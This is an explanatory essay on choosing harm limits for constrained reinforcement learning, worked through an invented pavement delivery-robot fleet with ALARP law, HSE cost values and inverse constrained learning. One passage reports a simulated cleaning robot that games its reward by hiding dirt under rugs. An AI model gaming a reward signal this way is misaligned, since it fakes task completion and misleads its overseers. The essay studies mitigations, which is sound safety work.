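Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an update disables both the robots' pedestrian detection and their speed limiter for a day. The fleet makes about 8,000 trips a day. At 0.4 contacts per trip, the robots would touch 3,200 people that day. If one contact in 100 at the higher speed were fatal, 32 people would die. These figures are invented, like the others for the fleet.

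On average, this fault adds 3.2 contacts a year, which is negligible in a budget of 5,000, but it also adds 0.032 deaths a year, nearly two-thirds of the 0.05 that the company tolerates. The contact budget misses this because it assumes that one contact in 100,000 is fatal, whereas about one in 100 of the contacts this fault causes is fatal. A chance constraint or conditional value at risk wouldn't help if the company applied it to single trips, because even on the bad day most trips cost 0 or 1. The danger comes from thousands of trips going wrong together, so the company needs a limit on accidents that kill many people as well as a limit on average deaths.

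If the company counts one day's deaths as a single accident, the British line for major accidents allows 32 deaths about once in 3,200 years. The faulty update is three times as likely as that. The steeper Dutch line allows 32 deaths only about once in a million years, so the faulty update would be 1,000 times too likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how AI companies could set risk limits, reports that the Dutch nuclear industry uses the same line, and that limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. Choosing a societal limit from this literature could therefore change the company's answer by a factor of 100,000, far more than arguing about its share of the tolerated risk would.

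Training the policy to a lower d does not reduce the risk from a faulty update, because the update replaces or bypasses the policy. The company can reduce the number of people at risk by sending each update to ten of its 1,000 robots first. If the fault appears within a day, the expected number of deaths falls from 32 to 0.3.

### A limit for each manoeuvre

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, describes driving software with a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The paper defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each moment, the software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk of each. If any path falls below R_max, the software discards those above the limit. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist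 if overtaking would exceed R_max.

To choose R_max, Geisslinger and colleagues compare the risks of automated cars with those of other types of transport in *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023). They weigh risk against benefit, as regulators do when they approve medicines, and allow for ethical and psychological effects on whether people accept the cars. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger describes the benchmark as the human driver, combined with studies of acceptance. In a simulation of 2,000 traffic scenarios, the 2023 paper found that lower thresholds can reduce the risk of the chosen paths. This supports using a threshold but not any particular value, since a stricter filter would be expected to reduce risk wherever it was set.

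Their argument that society already accepts such thresholds is sound but limited. A speed limit in a town implies a trade-off between safety and traffic flow, even though nobody states it as a probability. But authorities can set speed limits for decades without deriving them from a tolerated number of deaths.

Unlike a limit on each manoeuvre, a budget for each trip lets a robot take a larger risk with one person if it takes less with the others. Suppose the robot passes ten people on a trip. A budget of 0.0017 contacts allows an average of 0.00017 per pass. Making 0.00017 the maximum for every pass instead gives each pedestrian some protection of their own. The total will then usually be well below the budget, because most passes are safer than the maximum.

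However, the car can exceed R_max. If every path is above the limit, the software considers all of them and chooses by risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed. Geisslinger accepts that this will sometimes happen. The exception is unavoidable because the car must do something, but R_max alone therefore doesn't bound the yearly harm. To estimate that harm, an operator would also have to know how often the exception applies and how dangerous the available paths are when it does.

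### From cost to harm

The Munich software scores harm as the estimated probability of a serious injury, which the researchers fitted to American crash records using the change in speed, the angle of impact and whether the person was inside a vehicle. Using this score as a robot's training cost would have a clear advantage over counting contacts, because it would penalize a fast bump more than a slow one.

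The delivery company would still need new data before it could use the model, which is based on road crashes. Geisslinger notes that the model is inaccurate near zero speed, where it predicts some harm when there should be none. He considers this unimportant for cars, but for robots that travel at walking pace, much of the harm would occur at speeds where the model is least accurate.

The budget for the robots depends just as heavily on q, the probability that a contact is fatal. If the true value is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the budget should be ten times smaller. Training can also change q. Suppose the company measures q on cautious robots and then trains faster ones that touch half as many people but kill one in 10,000 of them. The fleet now makes 2,500 contacts a year instead of 5,000, so it is well within budget, but it kills 0.25 people a year instead of 0.05, five times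 as many.

In a very simple world, a cost signal can be linked exactly to the outcome that matters. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot was supposed to carry the dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty. Trained on that reward alone, the robot hid dirt under rugs and delivered none to the bin.

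Osei defined a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has then been delivered, covered or left in the robot's grip. A delivered piece adds 1 to the true score, and each of the others adds 1 to the cost. Therefore

$$\text{sensor gain}=\text{true score}+\text{cost}.$$

If a hard rule caps the cost of each episode at K, the true score is at least the sensor gain minus K. With K = 1, a robot that clears all four cells from the sensor's view must have delivered at least three pieces. With K = 4, it may have delivered none. A robot that stands still stays within any K, because its sensor gain is zero.

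The proof assumes that each piece of dirt has exactly one fate, which holds because the robot can carry only one piece at a time. Osei says we shouldn't expect the identity to hold in settings without this property. The proof also assumes that the designer has listed every way to fool the sensor, which Osei could do because she built the grid. If the robot could push dirt under a cupboard, the sensor gain would rise by 1 with no delivery and no cost, and the bound would fail without any sign in the data.

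The experiments are weaker than the proof. They used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of the hard cap that the guarantee requires. The penalised robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain this behaviour. Osei's results also contain two discrepancies, neither of which affects the algebra. She describes the penalised robot's final behaviour as free of abandoned dirt, but her figures give it a cost of 1 with no covering, which means that it ended the episode holding a piece. She also reports a gain of 2 clean cells for the unconstrained robot, but the grid starts with 20 cells that count as clean and the final reading is 23, so the gain is 3.

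Listing every route to harm is much harder on a pavement. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a robot and falls, a count of contacts doesn't include the fall. Warg and colleagues include such accidents in their classification, along with frightening near misses, but admit that accidents between other road users are harder to define. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other people cause and the car can't prevent. That is reasonable for judging the car's driving, but a tolerated risk to residents covers deaths from the whole activity, so the company would have to subtract deaths from the excluded collisions before calculating d.

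If m is the number of deaths per trip that happen without any counted contact, and q_max is the highest fatality rate per contact that any trained policy might have, a cautious budget is

$$d\le\frac{rP/T-m}{q_{\max}}.$$

Suppose swerving cyclists account for 0.02 deaths a year. That leaves 0.03 of the tolerated 0.05 for contacts, so the budget falls from 0.0017 to 0.001 even if q stays at 1 in 100,000. If the uncounted deaths reach 0.05 a year, no positive budget is low enough, and the company has to change what it counts or how the robots behave around cyclists.

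Simulated costs need the same scrutiny. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures safety mainly by collisions in simulated driving, says that such figures can't replace validation in the real setting. It also warns that a safety mechanism may create unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy. A simulator might reproduce the number of contacts accurately but misrepresent their force or how people fall.

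### Scores with no known link to injury

Some costs are not counts of physical events, such as the side-effect penalty of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli or the harmfulness score of a language model's answer. The derivation doesn't work for either one, because there is no q. A tolerated risk of 1 in a million still gives 0.05 deaths a year for the town, but there is no figure for how many points of impact cause a death.

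The units of such a score are also arbitrary. If an engineer doubles every score and leaves d unchanged, the agent is allowed half as much of whatever the score measures. An average impact of 1 per trip might come from shifting a thousand leaves or from blocking a fire exit once in a thousand trips, and the agent will choose whichever earns more reward.

The company could try to estimate how scores relate to injuries by recording both. But five serious injuries a year would give it few cases, and it would have to check that high scores went with injury in the situations that training leads robots into. Even a strong correlation in old data could disappear once an agent optimises against the score. Without that evidence, the company can still use the score to compare two policies or to start with a very strict limit, but it can't justify claiming that a limit of 5 points keeps anyone's risk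 below 1 in a million.

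## Reducing harm below the limit, and what a tighter budget costs

If the delivery company adopts the budget of 0.0017 contacts per trip, its robots will probably use all of it and touch about 5,000 people a year. Li and colleagues' running and walking robots similarly used up a looser limit for little extra reward. The multiplier shrinks whenever cost is below the limit, so training gives the robots almost no incentive to cause less harm. They would stay below the limit only if the most profitable way to drive happened to cause fewer contacts.

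In Britain, an operator's duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) continues below the limit. If the company could prevent half of those 5,000 contacts for a few pounds each, it would be legally expected to do so, even though its robots already meet the budget.

### The duty below the limit

The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

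HSE built its guidance for inspectors on this judgment. Inspectors ignore a company's size and finances, so an operator can't argue that it can't afford a measure. If several options pass the test, the operator must take the one that leaves the least risk. HSE says the law prevents it from accepting a less protective option on the grounds that that option is much cheaper.

Most cases need no calculation, because established good practice specifies what to do. But HSE warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. A company with a new kind of machine may find no relevant good practice, and then it has to assess the risks and costs explicitly.

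### Putting harm and cost in the same unit

Regulators give harm a monetary value so that they can compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses values from 2003.

| Harm prevented | Value (2003) |
|---|---|
| Death | £1,336,800 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | £207,200 |
| Serious injury, with full recovery after three or four months | £20,500 |
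| Slight injury, such as cuts and bruises | £300 |

Guidance that HSE has since withdrawn put the value at about £1.65 million per death for 2008. HSE assumes that the value grows with national income per head, so anyone using either figure today would have to raise it.

The checklist applies its values to a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that chance would prevent £9,283 of expected harm over the plant's remaining 25 years. The operator must be ready to spend more than this, because it can reject a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE considers a factor above ten unlikely here, which gives a ceiling of about £93,000, and expects an operator who uses a smaller factor to justify it.

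No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. In the withdrawn guidance, the factor started at 1 and rose to a suggested maximum of 10 as the risk approached the intolerable level, but HSE admitted it didn't know how it should rise in between.

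HSE says the calculation can't justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and an operator can't use it to avoid good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

### The multiplier as a price

A constrained training run already produces an estimate of what it costs to reduce harm. Let V(d) be the highest reward any policy can earn within a budget of d. At the correct multiplier λ\*, no policy's reward minus λ\* times its excess cost is higher than V(d). Therefore, for every policy π,

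$$J_r(\pi)\le V(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Now take the best policy for some other budget d′. It earns V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

$$V(d')\le V(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

A straight line with slope λ\* thus touches the curve V at d and never passes below it. Where the curve is smooth, λ\* equals its slope V′(d), which is the extra reward per unit of added budget.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove this link between multiplier and slope for CMDPs. They also prove that the curve is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before, and each further unit of harm removed lowers reward by at least as much as the last.

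Suppose the company measures reward in pounds and finds that loosening the budget by 0.0001 contacts per trip would earn it another half a penny per trip. The multiplier is then £0.005/0.0001 = £50, so avoiding one contact costs the company £50 in lost earnings. To value the harm, take illustrative figures of £2 million per death and £250,000 per serious injury. One contact in 100,000 kills someone and one in 1,000 causes a serious injury, so avoiding a contact prevents

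$$\frac{£2{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}+\frac{£250{,}000}{1{,}000}=£20+£250=£270$$

of expected harm. The company would prevent £270 of harm for every £50 it gave up, so it should tighten the budget.

This answer depends heavily on what "serious injury" means. The £250,000 is close to the checklist's value for a permanent disability. If the injured pedestrians usually recover within four months, the checklist's values give only £34 per contact, and the company could argue that spending £50 isn't worthwhile. But with a disproportion factor of 2, it would have to spend up to £68, so the budget would still need tightening. The company should also count bruises, because HSE expects the benefits to include even minor injuries. If one contact in ten left a bruise worth £300, that would add £30 per contact.

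The multiplier from a single training run may be a poor estimate of this price, since it rises and falls with the sampled cost. The company can check it by training robots at two nearby budgets and dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in contacts. If the reward is in arbitrary points, the multiplier is too, and the company has to work out what a point is worth before comparing the multiplier with the value of an injury.

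The multiplier also reflects only the cost of reducing harm by changing how the robots drive. A padded shell or a better camera might prevent the same harm for less money, and under ALARP the company has to consider those options too.

### How far to tighten

Avoiding a contact costs £50 only at the present budget of 5,000 contacts a year. Suppose this price doubles whenever the fleet halves its contacts. If the robots touch n people a year, avoiding one more contact then costs £250,000/n, and cutting contacts from 5,000 to n reduces yearly earnings by £250,000 × ln(5,000/n). As before, the company cannot train robots that touch fewer than 300 people a year. The table shows where the company would stop cutting contacts if it would pay up to £270 times a disproportion factor to avoid each one. All the inputs are invented.

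| Disproportion factor | Most it pays to avoid a contact | Contacts per year | Earnings lost per year | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £270 | 926 | £422,000 | £1.10 million |
| 2 | £540 | 463 | £595,000 | £1.22 million |
| 10 | £2,700 | 300 | £703,000 | £1.27 million |

In the last row, the company stops because it can't train safer robots. Its last reduction costs £833 per contact, far less than the £2,700 it would pay.

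The average resident's risk of death is 1 in a million at the original budget, which suggests a factor near the bottom of the range. The newspaper seller, whose stall stands on the robots' main route, faces 1 in 20,000, so a higher factor would be appropriate for contacts on her street, and the company could apply it there without slowing the rest of the fleet. HSE recommends this kind of local assessment because a measure that costs too much across a whole system may be reasonable where the risk is highest.

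The guidance may require more than the table suggests. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, which here is 5,000 contacts a year. Going from there to 300 costs £703,000 and prevents £1.27 million of harm, so it passes even with a factor of 1. Tightening one contact at a time with the same factor would stop at 926, because each further reduction costs more than the harm it prevents. Assessing the whole change at once lets the net benefit of the early reductions offset the net cost of the later ones, and makes the result depend on how dangerous the fleet was to begin with. An operator should therefore report both comparisons, particularly if only one of them supports its budget.

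### A limit and a price together

The company could calculate where to stop and enter that number as the new budget. But its estimate of the curve might be wrong, and the curve will move whenever the routes, the robots or the training method change. A more direct approach puts the price into the objective and keeps the limit as a ceiling:

$$\max_\pi\;J_r(\pi)-p\,J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d_{\max}.$$

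Here p is the minimum price of a unit of cost, such as £270 times the disproportion factor, and d_max is the highest tolerable budget. With a multiplier μ ≥ 0 for the ceiling, the training objective becomes

$$J_r(\pi)-pJ_c(\pi)-\mu\big(J_c(\pi)-d_{\max}\big)=J_r(\pi)-(p+\mu)J_c(\pi)+\mu d_{\max}.$$

The total price per unit of cost is λ = p + μ, which can never fall below p. The usual update rule therefore needs only one change, a floor of p instead of zero:

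$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(p,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d_{\max})\big).$$

If the price alone brings contacts below the ceiling, μ falls to zero and training settles where V′(d) = p. In the example, a price of £540 gives 463 contacts a year, or 0.00015 per trip, compared with a ceiling of 0.0017. If the price is too low, contacts reach the ceiling and λ rises above p until they stay within it.

Unlike a fixed penalty used alone, this objective still limits the harm if the price is too low. The price also comes from an estimate of the damage, not from a guess about which penalty will produce a particular collision rate. It has to be in the same unit as the reward, so if a finished trip scores 1 point and earns the company £3, a price of £540 becomes 180 points.

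The penalty can't replace the limit. If the newspaper seller's corner is profitable enough, the extra earnings there may outweigh the penalty for hitting her, so her street needs its own limit.

A limit on harm can be very lenient if the harm below it has no price. The tolerability limit of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a budget of 0.17 contacts per trip. At £270 each, those contacts would do £135 million of harm a year, or £45 per delivery. A company could therefore stay within the limit while doing more harm per delivery than almost any delivery is worth.

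When contacts are priced, making them less dangerous can also make them more frequent. Suppose soft bumpers halve the chance that a contact causes death or injury, so the company halves its price per contact to £135 and retrains. On the invented curve with a factor of 1, the robots now touch 1,852 people a year instead of 926, and the total harm is still £250,000. The whole safety gain has gone into faster deliveries. The gain cancels exactly only on this curve, but a lower price generally leads to more contacts. HSE allows operators to relax a control when circumstances change, provided the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. The company would therefore have to show that keeping the old driving style as well as the bumpers would cost grossly more than the extra safety was worth.

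### Letting training adjust the limit

Some researchers have automated the choice of limit by a similar comparison of costs and gains. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, have the designer state a nominal limit and a function h(u), which gives the cost of exceeding that limit by u. Training then searches for a model and a relaxation u at the same time. They developed the method for models that minimise prediction error. In the notation for an agent that maximises reward, it solves

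$$\max_{u\ge0}\;V(d+u)-h(u),$$

and, if the best relaxation is above zero, it satisfies

$$h'(u^*)=V'(d+u^*)=\lambda^*.$$

At a resilient equilibrium, loosening the limit slightly more would add as much relaxation cost, h, as reward. The name comes from ecology, where a resilient system adapts to a disturbance. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and there is only one if h is strictly convex, meaning that each further unit of relaxation adds more to h than the last.

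The software raises the relaxation u when the multiplier λ exceeds h′(u), because relaxing the limit slightly more would then improve the objective by more than it adds to the penalty. It lowers u when λ is smaller than h′(u). With a quadratic penalty (β/2)u², u settles at λ/β, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows, so a larger β permits less relaxation. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the idea to fine-tuning language models, notes that the original hard limit returns as the penalty goes to infinity.

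Hounie and colleagues tested the method on two image-classification problems. In the first, many clients trained a shared model without pooling their data, and the nominal constraint required each client's error to stay close to the average. The method relaxed this constraint most for clients with more images from rare classes, because reducing their error hurt average performance the most. The researchers then ranked the clients by accuracy and compared each with the client at the same rank under fixed constraints.

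| Dataset and imbalance ratio | Ranks where accuracy improved | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10, 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most clients gained a little and a few lost a lot. Hounie and colleagues intended this, to stop a few difficult clients from holding back the rest. Applied to a safety limit, the same approach would give the least protection to the people who are hardest to protect. ALARP also takes the difficulty of protection into account, but only below a ceiling that applies to everyone.

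In the second problem, a classifier of handwritten digits had to remain accurate when the images were rotated, shifted or resized, without being told which of these changes occurred in the data. The method relaxed the constraints for irrelevant changes much more than for relevant ones, and it beat fixed constraints by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points on all five versions of the dataset. This is reasonable evidence that the method can correct a badly chosen constraint whose purpose is accuracy. But higher reward doesn't show that a limit on injuries was badly chosen, because that limit has a different purpose.

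Ding and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning and tested it in three small simulations. The first was a randomly generated task with 20 states and five actions, where a higher relaxation cost led to less relaxation. In the other two, a robot had to watch one area for as long as possible while spending a minimum time in each of two others. The researchers deliberately set minimum times that the robot couldn't meet. In the larger version, the robot never watched the main area when trained with fixed limits, but divided its time among all three areas when trained with the resilient method. A designer who sets impossible limits therefore still gets a workable policy and can see how far training had to relax each limit.

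The designer still has to choose the relaxation cost. Both papers use a quadratic cost, αu² for a single limit, and vary α to show how the limit changes. The results below are for three values of α in the delivery fleet example, with a nominal limit of 5,000 contacts a year and the same invented earnings curve.

| α (pounds) | Relaxed limit, contacts per year | Multiplier at that limit |
|---|---|---|
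| 0.1 | 5,239 | £48 |
| 0.01 | 6,830 | £37 |
| 0.001 | 13,956 | £18 |

Someone who doesn't know whether the limit should be 5,000 or 14,000 is unlikely to know whether α should be 0.1 or 0.001. The limit is easier to discuss than α because it is a number of contacts, which are physical events on the pavement.

A quadratic cost also favours relaxation. Its slope is zero at the nominal limit, so a small excess is barely penalised, and training loosens every limit that restricts the agent. This is the opposite of ALARP, which requires an operator to look for reductions below the limit.

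The method can fit ALARP with a different h. The designer sets the nominal limit at zero, so that every contact counts as a relaxation, and lets h(u) = pu up to d_max and infinity beyond it. This gives exactly the limit-plus-price objective. Hounie and colleagues show that a linear relaxation cost is equivalent to a fixed penalty as long as the constraint is at or above its nominal level, which is always true when that level is zero. Their algorithm can then find the budget, but the designer has to set the price p and the ceiling d_max from evidence about harm.

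### ALARP for a trained model

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the principle to deciding whether to use a machine-learning model. Their example is a neural network used to detect defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare it with a human inspector, whom they assume to be perfect, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks an image only when the network predicts one of the two more dangerous defects.

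The network misclassified 15 of 246 test images, and in nine of those it labeled a defective weld as sound. The researchers combined its error rates with the costs of inspection, repair and failure to calculate the expected cost per image.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
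| Incompletely penetrated | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid has the lowest cost for sound welds, and the inspector has the lowest cost for every kind of defect. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. Whether the same network is a reasonable choice could therefore depend on the workshop's defect rate.

They also calculate the value of testing the network further. For 100 images of incompletely penetrated welds, perfect knowledge of its error rates would be worth at most £5,107. They place ALARP at the point where further testing would cost more than it gains. Although three of the five researchers list an affiliation with HSE, this cost-benefit rule omits British law's requirement that the cost be grossly disproportionate to the gain, so it would let an operator stop too early.

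The example also assigns a low cost to failure. The researchers' assumptions imply an average of about £97,500 for the worst kind of weld failure, less than a tenth of the checklist's value for one death. The method would also work with higher figures, which would make the inspector more attractive. An operator who used the example's costs for a pressure vessel with people working beside it would leave out most of the potential harm from the comparison.

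### Objections to preset limits and to prices

Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, who study risk in Norway's offshore oil industry, argue against setting risk criteria in advance because people then focus on meeting the criteria instead of finding good, cost-effective ways to make an installation safer. If an analysis puts the risk just above the limit, for example, adjusting the assumptions may be easier than changing the design.

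The objection is even stronger for a learning agent. An engineer may still fix an obvious hazard on a platform that has already passed, out of professional pride or concern for the crew. An agent trained with only a limit has no incentive to reduce harm further once it meets that limit. But the objection applies only to using a limit alone. Adding a penalty for each unit of harm answers most of it, because the agent then has a reason to keep reducing harm below the limit.

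A price can also become a test to pass. The company could describe its injuries as temporary, which would lower the estimated harm per contact from £270 to £34, and conclude that its present budget is fine. HSE requires a sensitivity analysis for this reason. It notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a measure that fails the test by less than that hasn't clearly failed.

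Britain's nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. Many who gave evidence to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) thought that operators and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" in a way that encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce's final report recommended that the government issue statutory directions on how to interpret ALARP. Ministers accepted the principle of all its recommendations, and Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025) reports that they published guidance with nine principles for applying the test. The complaints come largely from people who pay for safety measures, so they are weak evidence that the measures were wasteful. But an operator that doesn't know what factor counts as "gross" can't tell when it has done enough, and a published factor would help.

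The £2 million figure is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Many people object to putting any price on a life, partly because they mistake this figure for what someone would accept in exchange for dying.

A budget implies a price for harm even if nobody states one. The company's original budget stopped at £50 per contact. If a death counts eight times as much as a serious injury, as in the illustrative values, that budget treats preventing a death as worth £370,000 and a serious injury as worth £46,000. Nobody chose those figures, and few people would defend them. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that using evidence-based values more widely would make decisions more consistent,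 leading to more protection in some areas and less where the benefits don't justify the cost.

These replies don't address who gains and who loses. The delivery company keeps the £50, while a pedestrian is hit. The £20 measures what people would pay for their own safety, but it doesn't show that they have agreed to give up that safety so the company can earn more. A disproportion factor shifts the balance towards the pedestrian, but applying one doesn't mean the pedestrian has agreed. The price is therefore easier to defend as the minimum a company must be willing to spend on safety than as a fee that entitles it to hit people.

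## Inferring the limit from behaviour and stated preferences

A designer could try to learn the budget from people instead of deriving it from a regulator's figure or a price for harm. The delivery company could study how carefully human couriers work, or ask the town's residents how much risk they would accept.

### The risks people already run

Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), looked for acceptable levels of risk in accident statistics. He argued that society had used trial, error and correction to reach acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. If so, the statistics reflect those balances, and planners can use the statistics to predict what risks people will accept from a new technology. This method is called revealed preference.

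Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person for several activities, which he classed as voluntary or involuntary. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones, and the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit. People also seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of death from disease.

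HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, and its limit for the public is ten times stricter. If a designer treated work as a voluntary risk and applied Starr's factor of 1,000 instead of HSE's factor of ten, the public's limit would be 1 in a million. The delivery fleet's budget would fall from 0.17 contacts per trip to 0.0017.

Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results.

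| Activities | Starr: risk rises with | Otway and Cohen: risk rises with |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Cube of the wage | Roughly the extra pay itself, after subtracting $2 an hour of basic pay |
| Voluntary activities | Cube of the benefit | Benefit to the power 1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | Cube of the benefit | About the sixth power of the benefit |

The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary activities cross, so the ratio between them differs at every level of benefit. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in benefit changes the ratio by a factor of about 16,000.

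Starr's involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards had no estimated benefit, so their position was arbitrary. Starr estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

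Otway and Cohen don't offer their own curves as a replacement, because moving a single point would change them greatly. They agree that people seem to accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, and note that Starr properly qualified his results. His data therefore give some reason to protect pedestrians more than people who choose a dangerous activity, but don't establish how much more.

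### Accepted and acceptable risk

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the existing risk, the acceptable risk and the benefit of 30 activities and technologies.

The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, and they saw little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits. Both findings are a problem for Starr's premise that society has already balanced risks against benefits. A correlation appeared only when the researchers replaced the current risk levels with the levels respondents considered acceptable. The respondents thus agreed with Starr that a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

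People may therefore accept a risk in practice that they consider unacceptable, either because they don't know about it or because they can't avoid it. Starr's method can't detect either case, because accident statistics don't distinguish willing passengers from unwilling ones.

Surveys have other weaknesses. The members of one civic group don't represent the American public, and respondents give up nothing by calling a risk too high. Someone who demands safer cars in a questionnaire might refuse to pay for one. The respondents' trade-offs between risk and benefit also depended on other features of each risk, which the researchers reduced to two basic dimensions. People's stated risk tolerance for cars may therefore not apply to pavement robots, even if the benefits are similar.

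If the delivery company surveyed the town, the wording could affect the answer. The company could describe a budget of 0.0017 contacts per trip as 5,000 contacts a year, five serious injuries a year, one death every 20 years on average, or a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million for the average resident. Residents might accept the budget when given the last description and reject it when given the first. A fair survey would include all four descriptions, along with the effect of a stricter limit on delivery times and prices.

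The residents would also disagree with one another. Suppose half would accept 5,000 contacts a year, but a quarter would accept no more than 100. Someone would still have to choose a budget from the range of survey answers.

### Learning a cost function from an expert

Machine-learning researchers have developed a more detailed way to infer constraints from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and estimates a cost function that would explain why the expert didn't get more of it. For example, if skilled couriers always go around a playground when cutting through it would be faster, the method can infer that cutting through has a cost.

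Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, developed a method for constraints on average cost, as in a CMDP. Most earlier methods learned hard rules about which actions are forbidden. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The designer supplies the expert's demonstrations, a reward function and a limit β, which plays the role of d.
2. The software finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within β, using the current cost function.
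3. It changes the cost function to make the policies found so far as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost within β.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the new policy behaves like the expert.

If Π is the set of policies found so far and π_E is the expert's policy, the third step solves

$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le\beta.$$

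Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually reproduces the expert's behaviour if, among other conditions, no other policy earns exactly the same reward. In practice they replace the minimum with a weighted average over the policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. This version still recovered the true cost function more accurately than two other methods on four small simulated tasks. On one of them, its mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 and 0.25.

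They also used about 100 recorded trajectories from German motorways. The learned cost function implied a gap of three to four seconds between the centres of successive cars, or 60 to 80 metres at 72 km/h. That gap is plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so the researchers couldn't measure the error.

The limit β is an input, and changing it changes the learned costs. Gaurav and colleagues compared limits of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on two grid tasks. At higher limits, the software assigned high costs to more actions, and the learned cost function was further from the true one. A higher limit lets the expert's behaviour have a higher cost, so the third step can raise costs more widely. The designer's choice of β therefore also influences which actions count as harmful.

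### Why behaviour doesn't determine the limit

Gaurav and colleagues fix β in advance because demonstrations can't determine the limit separately from the cost function. For any positive number k,

$$J_{kc}(\pi)=k\,J_c(\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad J_{kc}(\pi)\le k\beta\iff J_c(\pi)\le\beta.$$

Doubling both the cost and the limit leaves the permitted policies unchanged. For example, the robots may behave in exactly the same ways with a cost of 1 per contact and a limit of 0.0017 as with a cost of 2 and a limit of 0.0034. An expert would behave identically under both, so we cannot infer which one applies from any number of demonstrations.

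Doubling both the cost per contact and the limit halves the Lagrange multiplier, so the penalty per contact stays the same. Behaviour can therefore show, at best, how much reward an expert gives up to avoid a contact, which is a penalty like the ones in the previous section.

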